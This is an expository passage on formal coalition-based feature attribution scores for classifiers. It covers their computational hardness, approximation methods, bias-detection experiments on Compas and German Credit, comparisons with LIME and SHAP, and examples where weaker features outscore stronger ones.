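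In an ensemble, a counterexample reaches one leaf in each tree, and the trees vote or add up their outputs. With k trees of m leaves each, there are up to mᵏ combinations of leaves to consider. For a fixed number of trees, this is polynomial in the size of the trees, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Making the trees smaller without reducing their number leaves the problem hard. Practical ensembles are often too large for this to help. An ensemble of 25 trees with eight leaves each can have more than 10²² combinations, and a solver is unlikely to succeed unless it can rule out most of them in bulk.

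Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that, for neural networks, the deletion procedure still needs one NP-hard check per feature, which limits it to fairly small networks. Much of this work also weakens the guarantee by letting the free features move only a short distance from their actual values.

Their own paper deals with an easier kind of network, which runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results. The program works out how far each feature could push the total towards the other class. A set of fixed features is sufficient if the combined push of the other features is too small to change the class. Fixing the features with the strongest push therefore gives a smallest sufficient set, and a binary search finds how many to fix. Once the program has worked out each feature's push, the search needs about seven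 checks for 100 features.

*FAME* (2026) speeds up the checks for general networks by computing outer bounds on the network's output. If the bounds rule out a change of class, the set is sufficient. If they don't, the program may keep a feature it could have freed. The resulting sets are sufficient but not always minimal, so a score computed from them could give credit to an irrelevant feature.

### Why the sets multiply

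A small model can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, even when its checks take little computation. For example, a decision tree might inspect 20 parts of a machine in turn. If a part works, the tree moves on to the next. If the part is broken, the tree passes or rejects the machine based on the spare for that part. If all 20 parts work, the machine passes.

Suppose all the parts and spares work. The machine fails only if some part and its spare are both broken, so the contrastive sets are the 20 pairs of a part and its spare. A minimal sufficient set contains one member of each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such sets, even though the tree has only 40 decision nodes and 41 leaves. These sets all have 20 members, so listing only the smallest ones would not shorten the list. Audemard and colleagues prove that predictions by decision trees can have exponentially many minimal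 sufficient sets, even if the depth of the tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The scores in this example are easy to find without a list, because each feature is in exactly half the sets. More generally, Audemard and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula and run a model counter, software that counts a formula's solutions without visiting each one. This gives them both the number of sets and the share that contains each feature, and they found it practical in many cases. (They call the share "explanatory importance", but it is the Holler-Packel share.)

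In general, however, computing a Holler-Packel share is #P-hard. Yu and colleagues prove that this holds even when the full list of contrastive sets is given and each set has only two members. In that case, we can draw the features as points and the contrastive sets as lines between them. A minimal sufficient set is then a minimal vertex cover, a group of points that touches every line but would miss at least one if any point were removed. Counting minimal vertex covers is known to be #P-complete.

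The last step of the proof is to show that a feature's share determines the number of sets. The proof does this by joining two copies of the drawing and counting the covers of the result. The count is wrong because it omits covers in which a point is unnecessary within its own copy but needed for the lines to the other copy. The theorem is still correct, as a simpler construction shows.

Suppose a prediction has N minimal sufficient sets, and we add two features, u and v, so that {u, v} is a contrastive set and so is {u, w} for every old feature w. A minimal sufficient set that contains u already hits all the new pairs, so the rest of it is one of the N old sets. The only one without u consists of v and every old feature. There are now N + 1 minimal sufficient sets, and u is in N of them, so its share is N/(N + 1). If the share is 3/4, for example, then N is 3. Anyone who could compute shares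 quickly could therefore count vertex covers quickly.

Even deciding whether a feature's share is above zero can be difficult. In their first paper on the score, Yu and colleagues point out that the share is above zero exactly when the feature is relevant. Deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers written as a list of alternative conditions, like the lender's rule, but takes polynomial time for a decision tree.

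Responsibility is also hard to compute, even though it uses only one set per feature. The highest responsibility score for a prediction is one over the size of the smallest sufficient set, and finding that size is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. SHAP scores for the same tree take polynomial time. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, find that for a broader class of models, the shortest contrastive sets are fairly easy to list but even one shortest sufficient set is hard to find. Responsibility based on contrastive sets therefore takes much less computation for decision trees.

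### All sufficient sets, or only the minimal ones

The Shapley value of the sufficiency game depends on every sufficient set, minimal or not. Létoffé and colleagues say that nobody has yet devised a polynomial-time algorithm for computing it exactly. Cheap checks don't solve the problem. Consider a linear classifier that adds up the weights of the features that are switched on and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. If all the features are on and no weight is negative, a set is sufficient when its own weights reach the threshold. This is a weighted vote, and computing Shapley values for weighted votes is #P-complete. (If the weights are small whole numbers, there are reasonably fast methods.)

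Given a complete list of minimal sufficient sets, the Deegan-Packel score can be computed in a single pass. The Shapley value also depends on how the sets overlap, and Bienvenu and colleagues note that working through all these interactions can take a lot of computation even when the list is manageable.

The difference between the two approaches is clearest for databases. Database theorists often measure "data complexity", which is how the computation required grows with the database when the query is fixed. For conjunctive queries, which require several facts that fit together, and for unions of such queries, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of minimal supports takes polynomial time to compute if the weights are easy to compute. The drastic Shapley value is #P-hard to compute even for some very simple conjunctive queries.

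The positive result has a short proof. A query that combines three facts never has a minimal support with more than three members, so a program can test every set of up to three facts. In a database of 1,000 facts, that is about 167 million sets, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets that the drastic Shapley value ranges over. To score a fact, the program counts the minimal supports of each size with and without that fact in the database. The difference is the number of supports of that size that contain the fact. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that a database system can do the counting with ordinary SQL queries run in parallel.

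This advantage does not carry over to classifiers in general. The model corresponds to the query, and its minimal sufficient sets can grow with the number of features. In the machine example these sets have 20 members, and for a machine with 200 parts they would have 200. The database result has a similar limit, because computing the weighted sums becomes #P-hard when the query can also grow, even for queries with a fairly simple structure.

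### Stopping early

If listing every set would take too long, a program can stop the loop at any time and compute the scores from the sets found so far. The scores depend on which sets it found first. The table shows raw Deegan-Packel scores for the loan applicant. In the second run, the program tries to free Credit first, then Bank, Age and Purpose.

| Order of freeing | Sets found | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank |
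|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | {Bank} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Age first | {Bank}, {Credit} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit first | {Age, Purpose} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit first | {Age, Purpose}, {Bank} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Either | all three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the second run, Credit ranks last after two of the three sets, though its true score is tied for the highest. In the first run, Age and Purpose look irrelevant until the final set appears. Raw scores from an unfinished run can be too low but not too high, because further sets never reduce them. Shares can be too high or too low. For example, after one round of the second run, Age has a Holler-Packel share of 1, but its true share is 1/3.

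*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies the score to simple machines that accept or reject strings, describes it as an "unbiased" measure of influence. The score can be unbiased only if it is computed from the complete list of sets, because an unfinished list is biased towards the sets that the program reaches first.

Yu and colleagues try to reduce this distortion by finding a varied selection of sets early. The loop above looks for contrastive sets and finds sufficient sets along the way. Swapping the two lists makes it look for sufficient sets directly. This version finishes sooner, but the first sets it finds tend to resemble one another because the search moves between candidates in small steps. Yu and colleagues therefore look for contrastive sets first and later switch to looking for sufficient sets, keeping everything found so far.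 They switch when the last 50 sufficient sets are on average at least twice as large as the last 50 contrastive sets, or when the size of a new contrastive set is within one feature of the recent average.

They tested the three versions on 75 predictions by boosted trees, with 25 to 40 trees per class. The inputs were handwritten digits, chest X-rays, news headlines and tweets.

| Version | Mean time to exact scores | Fastest | Slowest |
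|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient sets directly | 3,255 s | 2 s | 29,191 s |
| Contrastive sets first, no switch | 19,312 s | 9 s | 55,952 s |
| Contrastive sets first, then switch | 3,510 s | 9 s | 30,882 s |

Yu and colleagues compared the approximations over time, measured as a fraction of what the slowest version needed for the same prediction. Targeting contrastive sets gave a smaller average error (the sum of the differences from the exact shares) than the direct search for the first 4% of that time. It also ranked the features better for about the first 1%, as measured by rank-biased overlap and by Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of features. For a prediction that takes the average 19,312 seconds, these periods last about 13 minutes and 3 minutes. After them, the direct search did better. The switching version stayed close to whichever of the others was performing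 better.

So the switch mainly helps users who stop within the first few minutes, and slows the others slightly. The accuracy of the early scores is less clear. Yu and colleagues rescaled the errors for each prediction to run from 0 to 1, so their curves show which version is more accurate but not how far the scores are from the true values. They also had to shrink the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 10 × 10 to compute exact scores for comparison. Approximation matters most for the full-size images, and the tests can't show how well it works on them.

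### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value of the sufficiency game is easier to approximate because it is an average over random orders. In 2009 Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published a sampling method for Shapley values in general, which nuSHAP applies to this game. In each random order, exactly one feature makes the fixed set sufficient, and a feature's estimated score is the fraction of sampled orders in which it does so. In 1,200 random orders of the loan features, we would expect Credit to make the set sufficient about 500 times and Age about 100 times.

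The estimates always add up to 1. The number of orders needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of features, but it rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. Létoffé and colleagues report settings that require an error of at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. By the usual formula for estimating a proportion, this takes about 660,000 orders for a feature whose score is near 1/2.

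The Holler-Packel share has no equally simple sampling method, because sampling for it would require drawing minimal sufficient sets with equal probability. Running the deletion procedure in random orders does not give each set an equal chance, as the loan example showed.

### Checking against a sample of inputs

For models that can be checked quickly, such as decision trees, nuSHAP can test sufficiency exactly, so the only error comes from sampling the orders. For complex models, it instead uses the sample-based test from the comparison with SHAP, which looks for counterexamples only in a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. The training data can also serve as the table. The test takes one pass through the table, whatever the model.

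Létoffé and colleagues report that nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per prediction on the tabular datasets, while SHAP took between almost nothing and 28 seconds. On the digit images, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. The comparison may make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it reused inputs that SHAP had already generated.

In exchange, the program does not have the guarantee. It accepts every sufficient set but can also accept insufficient ones, so its sets tend to be too small, whereas *FAME*'s bounds can make sets too large.

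Suppose the lender's table contains many rejected applicants, all of whom wanted a car and some of whom were aged 30. No rejected applicant in the table has the same Purpose as ours, so {Purpose} appears sufficient. The minimal sets in the table are then {Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}, and each of these features gets a Shapley value of 1/3. The true values are 1/12 for Purpose and 5/12 each for Credit and Bank. Age gets 0, although its true value is 1/12.

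Features with many possible values make such errors more likely. If nobody else in the table is exactly 30, {Age} passes on its own because no row can contradict it. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore let the user decide how close two values must be to count as the same. If ages within five years of each other match, more rows can contradict {Age}, but the program then tests something slightly different, whether being between 25 and 35 guarantees the loan.

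## What have the scores been used for, and what did the tests find?

Researchers have used coalition-based scores to look for hidden bias, judge other attribution tools, shorten explanations and explain database query results. Most of this work shows how to compute the scores in a new setting. Only the bias tests compare the scores with an answer the researchers knew in advance.

### Looking for hidden bias

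Biradar and colleagues compared their three scores with SHAP and with LIME, a 2016 tool that samples inputs near the instance and fits a simple linear model to the predictions there. They used two public datasets. Compas covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, each labeled "high" or "low" risk, and its sensitive feature is race. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, each labeled "good" or "bad", and its sensitive feature is gender.

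The test classifier bases its decisions on race, the sensitive feature, for ordinary data and on unrelated features for unusual inputs. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can miss the bias in such classifiers because both tools query the model on artificial inputs. The test has one version for each tool. Most of the real defendants count as ordinary data, so a good explanation should usually rank race first.

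The table shows how often each feature came first among the 618 Compas defendants in the test set.

| Test and method | Race first | Unrelated feature 1 first | Unrelated feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME test: LIME | 0% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| LIME test: responsibility | 92.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| LIME test: Holler-Packel | 84.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| LIME test: Deegan-Packel | 84.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
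| SHAP test: SHAP | 41.6% | 25.2% | 21.5% |
| SHAP test: responsibility | 94.6% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| SHAP test: Holler-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| SHAP test: Deegan-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

Biradar and colleagues conclude that their scores give more robust and reliable explanations than LIME and SHAP. Judging by the first column, the responsibility score does best.

The other two columns change how that result should be read. The responsibility rows add up to more than 200% because features with equal scores share a rank. In the LIME test, an unrelated feature ranks first or joint first for 60.1% of defendants, so race can rank first alone for at most 39.9%. In the SHAP test, the limit is 38.2%, which is below SHAP's own 41.6%. SHAP scores are rarely exactly equal, so ties should hardly affect its figure.

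Such ties arise when the smallest minimal sufficient sets containing each feature are the same size. Suppose a defendant has two minimal sufficient sets, one made up of race and the two unrelated features, and the other of race, age and prior convictions. Both sets have three members, so responsibility gives all five features 1/3. Holler-Packel gives race 2 and the others 1, and Deegan-Packel gives race 2/3 and the others 1/3.

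The two counting scores therefore perform much better. Holler-Packel would place race strictly above both unrelated features for at least 53.1% of defendants in the LIME test and 57.3% in the SHAP test, even if every unrelated feature that came first was tied with race and the two unrelated features never shared a tie.

Responsibility's higher figure in the first column may be a fault. According to Biradar and colleagues, when their scores did not give race a high score, the classifier had treated the case as unusual and had not decided it by race. If so, race decided the outcome for at most 84.5% of defendants in the LIME test, yet responsibility ranked race first for 92.1%. Responsibility would therefore have wrongly ranked race first for at least 7.6% of defendants.

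How much a tie matters depends on what the user wants to know. A joint first place for race would alert an auditor who only wants to know whether race plays any part in a decision, but the auditor could also skip the scores and check whether race is a relevant feature. Someone who wants to know the main reason for the decision learns less from a three-way tie between race and two features that the classifier did not use.

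In a second version of the test, which has only one unrelated feature, LIME still never ranks race first, but it ranks race second for 98.4% of defendants. A user who read the top two features would almost always see race.

### Repeating the tests

Biradar and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten variations of each dataset, made with different random seeds. The Compas results for their own scores changed little. In the SHAP test, race ranked first in an average of 93% of cases for responsibility and 84% for the two counting scores, with standard deviations of one or two percentage points. SHAP's rate averaged only 24%, so the 41.6% in the main results was high for SHAP. Responsibility put one of the unrelated features first in 67% of cases on average, so race ranked first alone in at most 33%.

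The German Credit results were much less stable. Biradar and colleagues discuss a single run in the main text. In that run, all three scores ranked gender first for every applicant in the LIME test, and no rate in either test was below 87%. The averages over ten runs are far lower. In this table, the unrelated feature is the loan rate as a percentage of income, and the figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points.

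| Method | LIME test: gender first | LIME test: loan rate first | SHAP test: gender first | SHAP test: loan rate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool under test | 0% | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Responsibility | 60% ± 33 | 44% ± 28 | 25% ± 28 | 23% ± 27 |
| Holler-Packel | 53% ± 39 | 33% ± 35 | 18% ± 23 | 15% ± 22 |
| Deegan-Packel | 53% ± 39 | 33% ± 35 | 18% ± 23 | 15% ± 21 |

In the SHAP test, the new scores ranked gender first only slightly more often than they ranked the loan rate first. With Holler-Packel, these two features together took at most a third of first places, so some other feature usually came first. That feature may help the classifier tell ordinary inputs from unusual ones. It would then belong to many sufficient sets, because a guarantee has to cover both kinds of input. The ranking could correctly show which features guarantee the prediction, but it would not help someone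 looking for gender bias.

The claim of better detection is well supported for the two counting scores on Compas. The support is weaker for responsibility, which mostly ranks race in a tie for first with other features. On German Credit, the scores still beat LIME and SHAP on average, but they do not reliably find the bias in a given run.

The tests also provide little evidence about which counting score to prefer. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel rank race first equally often in every Compas test and differ only in the lower places. Biradar and colleagues leave a proper comparison of their three scores to future work.

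### Judging LIME and SHAP by formal feature attribution

Yu and colleagues also compared their score, formal feature attribution (FFA), with LIME and SHAP. They treated FFA, which is the Holler-Packel share, as the correct answer and measured how far LIME's and SHAP's scores were from it.

Their first experiment used eleven tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained boosted trees on 80% of the data, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained every prediction on the remaining 20%. The models' average accuracy was 0.80. They listed all the minimal sufficient sets for each prediction, so the FFA scores were exact. They took the absolute values of the SHAP and LIME scores, which can be negative, and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

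They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, rank-biased overlap and the total error in the scores. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated rankings, while the overlap runs from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Error: LIME | Error: SHAP | Tau: LIME | Tau: SHAP | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 4.48 | 4.47 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
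| australian | 14 | 5.13 | 4.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| compas | 11 | 3.28 | 2.67 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| lending | 9 | 1.39 | 1.44 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| recidivism | 15 | 4.73 | 4.76 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The tau values are close to what unrelated rankings would give, and on lending they are clearly negative. The overlaps look better, but random rankings of so few features would also overlap somewhat, and Yu and colleagues do not report how much. The errors are the hardest to interpret because FFA scores add up to the average size of the minimal sufficient sets, while the rescaled LIME and SHAP scores can have any total. Two tools could therefore rank the features identically and still show a large error.

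In one Compas example, the model predicts that a Black man under 25, with three prior convictions and a misdemeanour charge, will reoffend within two years. FFA and LIME both rank the feature "Asian" (here, that he is not recorded as Asian) as the most important, while SHAP gives it very little weight.

That ranking seems odd for a man whose record already describes him as African American. This is probably because the trees' output depends strongly on the "Asian" entry, so guaranteeing the prediction usually requires holding that entry fixed, even though changing it would mark him as both African American and Asian. Very few people in Compas are recorded as Asian, so the entry hardly affects the averages that SHAP uses. The FFA score may correctly reflect that changing the entry could change the prediction, but few people would call the entry the main reason for the prediction.

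### Images and software defects

The second experiment used MNIST images of handwritten digits (1 against 3, and 1 against 7) and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Yu and colleagues explained 15 images for each task. They shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels to compute exact FFA scores, then compared these with LIME, SHAP and the scores from unfinished runs of their own method. The table gives Kendall's tau with the exact ranking.

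| Task | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 seconds | FFA after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

SHAP agrees with FFA much better here than on the tabular data. On the digits, SHAP takes less than a second to produce a ranking almost as close to the exact FFA ranking as FFA's own approximation is after ten seconds. LIME's rankings of the digits are, if anything, negatively correlated with the exact ones.

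Computing exact scores was infeasible for the full-size images (28 × 28 pixels), so the tests used FFA's scores after two hours as the standard. FFA's scores after ten seconds were again closer to the standard than those of LIME or SHAP, though its rankings for the digits were only slightly closer than SHAP's (0.44 against 0.42 for 1 and 3). This comparison favours FFA, because the early and late scores come from the same method and every set that a run finds in its first ten seconds is still in its list two hours later.

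The most practical application was software-defect prediction. Development teams use models to predict whether a code change will introduce a defect, so they can check the riskiest changes first. Yu and colleagues explained 500 predictions for each of two large open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. They used logistic regression models, which are simple enough that exact FFA scores can be computed within a second. The rankings from both LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation with FFA's, with Kendall's tau between −0.13 and 0.05. Yu and colleagues did not test whether FFA scores helped developers find more defects or find them faster.

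### A score as its own standard

All these comparisons are circular as evidence that FFA is the better tool, because Yu and colleagues define FFA from the minimal sufficient sets, take it as the true attribution, and call any distance from it an error. They call LIME's and SHAP's attributions "quite erroneous" when summarising the results, but are more careful in their conclusion, where they argue for good approximations "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure".

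The distance measure, Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap all give the same value whichever of SHAP and FFA is treated as the reference. A supporter of SHAP could therefore present the same numbers as a record of FFA's errors. Marques-Silva and colleagues' comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP has the same problem.

The experiments are still useful to someone who already wants to know which features guarantee a prediction. They show that LIME and SHAP are poor substitutes for FFA on tabular data, and that SHAP is a fast but rough substitute on small digit images. Weighting the sets by size made little difference in practice. After Yu and colleagues adjusted for their different scales, FFA and its weighted version (the Deegan-Packel score) gave almost identical values. The Compas bias tests were consistent with this.

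The bias tests avoid the circularity because the researchers chose what the classifier would use before they computed any scores. Researchers could run a similar test for defect prediction by training a model on data in which they had made one feature decisive, then seeing which tool ranked that feature first.

### Shortening explanations

In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) used FFA scores to help find shorter explanations. A minimal sufficient set can be too large for people to take in, so they looked for smaller sets that make the prediction highly probable without guaranteeing it. One version of their method starts with all the relevant features and tries to drop them in order of FFA score, lowest first, as long as the probability stays above a threshold. The ordinary version starts with a single minimal sufficient set and takes the order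 from random sampling.

In most cases, starting with all the relevant features did not make the final sets much larger. For random forests on the ionosphere dataset, with a threshold of 95%, the method cut 33 relevant features to an average of 2.9. The ordinary version started with sets averaging 21.5 features and also ended at 2.9.

However, there is little sign that the FFA scores improved the result. Across 17 datasets, the version with FFA scores produced longer sets than the ordinary version on nine, shorter sets on five and equally long sets on three. On the adult dataset, the FFA version stopped at 5.0 features, while the ordinary version reached 3.2. For neural networks that tell pairs of digits apart, with a threshold of 99%, the FFA version took an average of 261 seconds per explanation, compared with 146 for the ordinary version, and produced shorter sets for only one of the seven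 pairs. The two versions differ in both their starting point and their order, so these results don't isolate the effect of the FFA order.

### Words and database answers

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* applies FFA to the letters of a word. A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it. Programmers use finite automata to search text and inspect network traffic. One example accepts only "abcd", "bcda", "bccc", and words made of "ab", any letter from c to z, and then "e".

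The automaton rejects "accc". If we may replace letters but not add or remove any, we can get an accepted word by changing the first letter to b, or by changing both the second and the fourth. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {1} and {2, 4}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The first letter gets an FFA score of 1, the second and fourth get 1/2 each, and the third gets 0. A trace of the machine's steps would not show this directly, because it includes every letter the machine reads, whether or not it matters.

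Database researchers use "responsibility measure" for any score that divides the credit for a query's answer among the facts behind it. The name is confusing here because the measure that Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade favour for its computational properties uses the Deegan-Packel formula, not the responsibility score. They show that when a query contains a "not", the credit depends on what counts as an explanation. Their example is a query about a recipe with fish but no meat, on a database that has two recipes with fish, one of which also contains meat.

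If absent facts can receive credit, the presence of fish and the absence of meat in the meatless recipe get 1/2 each. If only facts in the database can, the presence of fish gets 1. The fish in the other recipe gets 0 either way. The three researchers consider this 0 desirable because that recipe does not satisfy the query, but they grant that it may sometimes be reasonable to count the fish as relevant. An older measure does give it credit, because its presence would make the query true if the database did not record the meat.

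In an earlier paper, Bienvenu and colleagues extended the scores to databases that come with an ontology, a set of general rules from which a program can infer unrecorded facts. For the most common family of ontology languages, computing the scores still takes polynomial time in the size of the data. The problem becomes #P-hard when a rule can pass a property along a chain of any length, as in "anything with a fish-based ingredient is fish-based". These mathematical results mean the scores are feasible to compute for many real databases, but they do not show whether the scores help anyone understand an answer.

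### Do the scores help people?

A search of arXiv, where most of this research appears, found no user study of coalition-based scores, and none of the works above tests the scores on people. A study may exist elsewhere. Yu and colleagues think non-experts would easily understand an FFA percentage, which is plausible but still a guess. For example, nobody seems to have checked whether a loan applicant who sees equal scores for Age and Credit would wrongly conclude that her age alone could have secured the loan.

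Researchers have run such studies on the more established tools. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1. Participants read about patients at low and high risk, then rated how well they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. The researchers planned a second study with medical students.

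*OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for testing explanations on people, includes an experiment on German Credit and one other dataset. Participants generally reported the most trust with LIME explanations, and they tended to report understanding the model better with LIME and SHAP than with the other methods. LIME explanations made the results less fair by objective measures, although participants' answers about fairness suggested the opposite. A study of coalition-based scores would therefore need to test what people can correctly infer from a ranking, as well as ask whether they find it clear.

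## When does a stronger feature get a lower score?

People will probably assume that a higher-ranked feature is stronger. To show that they are wrong about a particular ranking, we need a definition of "stronger" that doesn't depend on the scores. The mathematician John Isbell introduced one in voting theory in 1958, when he compared voters by asking whether one could always take the other's place in a coalition.

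### Dominance

Feature i dominates feature j if i can replace j in any sufficient set without loss of sufficiency. More exactly, for every set S that contains neither of them:

if S ∪ {j} is sufficient, then S ∪ {i} is sufficient.

Feature i strictly dominates j if i dominates j but j does not dominate i. For the successful loan applicant, whose minimal sufficient sets are {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}, Credit strictly dominates Age. Replacing Age with Credit in {Age, Purpose} gives {Credit, Purpose}, which is still sufficient, but replacing Credit with Age in {Credit} gives {Age}, which is not. Credit and Bank dominate each other, so they are interchangeable.

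Many pairs of features are not comparable in this way. If the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, neither 1 nor 3 dominates the other, because 1 contributes only with 2, and 3 only with 4.

Dominance separates clear misrankings from debatable ones. If i strictly dominates j, i can do everything j can to help guarantee the prediction, and more, so a score that ranks j above i is hard to defend as a measure of strength. If neither dominates the other, their order depends on how we weigh the different things they can do.

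In a weighted vote, dominance follows from the weights, since replacing a voter with a heavier one cannot lower a coalition's total. Local monotonicity requires that a voter with more weight never gets a lower score than one with less. Freixas and Kurz (2014) point out in *The Cost of Getting Local Monotonicity* that any score that respects dominance also satisfies local monotonicity. The requirement allows voters with different weights to get equal scores. In *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?*, Kurz describes a committee whose three members hold 47%, 36% and 17% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a motion, so all three arguably have equal influence.

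Requiring scores to respect dominance is also stricter than requiring "minimal monotonicity", a property in Létoffé and colleagues' table that all three coalition scores satisfy. Minimal monotonicity applies only when every minimal sufficient set that contains j also contains i. In that case j is useless without i, so i dominates j. The property doesn't cover two features that can each work without the other, and those are the pairs in which the stronger feature can get a lower score.

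### Sufficient alone, but outnumbered

Létoffé and colleagues give a simple example in which the Holler-Packel score clearly misranks features. A prediction has three minimal sufficient sets: {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 are each in two of the three sets, so each gets a share of 2/3. Feature 1 is in only one, so it gets 1/3, the same as features 6 and 7. Yet feature 1 strictly dominates all the rest. It guarantees the prediction alone, while feature 2 does so only in combination with four others.

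Weighting the sets by size corrects the ranking and puts feature 1 first. The raw Deegan-Packel scores are 1 for feature 1, 2/5 for each of features 2 to 5, and 1/5 for each of features 6 and 7. Feature 1 also ranks first in the sufficiency game, with a Shapley value of 17/21, while no other feature has more than 3/70.

Létoffé and colleagues say that simple problems in which Deegan-Packel gives clearly unsatisfactory results are harder to find, but five features are enough to construct one. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who owns a home, and also anyone who has a steady job and a reference from a landlord, an employer or a bank. For an applicant who has all five, the minimal sufficient sets are {Home}, {Job, Landlord}, {Job, Employer} and {Job, Bank}. The scores in the table come from direct calculation, not from a published source.

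| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Shapley, sufficiency game | Banzhaf, sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11/20 | 9/16 |
| Job | 3 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 7/16 |
| Each reference | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/16 |

Home strictly dominates Job, because Home is enough to secure the loan on its own and Job is not. Deegan-Packel still ranks Job first, with a score 1.5 times Home's.

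We can check the Shapley values by counting random orders. Job comes before Home in half of them. In one order in twenty, Job comes first and Home second, so Home still completes the set because no reference has arrived. Home therefore fails to complete the set with probability 1/2 − 1/20 = 9/20, and its Shapley value is 11/20. Job completes the set if it comes before Home but is not first overall, so its Shapley value is 1/2 − 1/5 = 3/10.

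The gap grows without limit as the lender accepts more kinds of reference. With k kinds, Job's Deegan-Packel score is k/2, while Home's stays at 1, so with ten kinds Job scores five times as high as Home. In the sufficiency game, however, Job's Shapley value never reaches 1/2, and Home's is always higher by 1/(k + 1).

Voting theorists already knew of such cases. Freixas and Kurz give an example with five voters of weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, where a motion needs a total weight of 3 to pass. The heaviest voter gets a Deegan-Packel score of 1, and the two voters with weight 2 get 3/2 each. Their calculations also show that no weighted vote with four or fewer voters has a Deegan-Packel reversal.

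### A linear model with visible weights

In all these examples, one feature is sufficient alone, which may seem a special circumstance. A standard example from the voting literature has no such feature. Five parties hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 of 100 seats, and 51 votes pass a motion. The same numbers define a linear classifier with five on/off features, which accepts if

35x₁ + 20x₂ + 15x₃ + 15x₄ + 15x₅ ≥ 51.

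Suppose all five features are on. No weight is negative, so a set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 51. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

| Weight | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Shapley, sufficiency game | Banzhaf, sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 9/20 | 11/16 |
| 20 | 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 5/16 |
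| 15 (three features) | 3 | 11/12 | 1/3 | 7/60 | 3/16 |

Holler gives normalised versions of the first two columns for the vote. The transfer to a classifier and the other columns are direct calculations.

Both counting scores rank the feature with weight 20 below the three with weight 15. The dominance is strict here too, since 35 and 20 together reach the threshold but 35 and 15 fall one short of it. This reversal would be especially confusing in practice because anyone can read the weights from the model. A user who saw a lower score for the feature with the larger weight would have good reason to suspect a bug.

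### Why weaker features collect more sets

The cause is the same in all three examples. If the stronger feature replaces the weaker one in a minimal sufficient set, the new set is still sufficient by dominance. But it may no longer be minimal, because the stronger feature can be sufficient with fewer other features.

In the linear model, feature 3 is in {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. Replacing it with feature 2 gives {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. Features 4 and 5 are now unnecessary, so both sets shrink to {1, 2}. In the home-loan example, replacing Job with Home gives {Home, Landlord}, {Home, Employer} and {Home, Bank}, which all shrink to {Home}. Job is in three minimal sets only because it needs a reference and any of the three is enough. A weak feature with many interchangeable partners can therefore be in more minimal sets than a strong feature that needs no partner.

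The Shapley and Banzhaf values of the sufficiency game avoid this because they also count sets with unnecessary features. In the linear model, feature 2 is critical to five sufficient sets, but only two of them are minimal. Feature 3 is critical to three, all minimal.

These two values never reverse dominance. Suppose i dominates j. If j is critical to a set that lacks i, then i is critical to the set formed by replacing j with i. If j is critical to a set that contains both, then so is i, since otherwise the set's other features would suffice with j but not with i, which contradicts dominance. So i is critical at least as often as j among the sets of each size. If the dominance is strict, i is critical more often, and its score is strictly higher.

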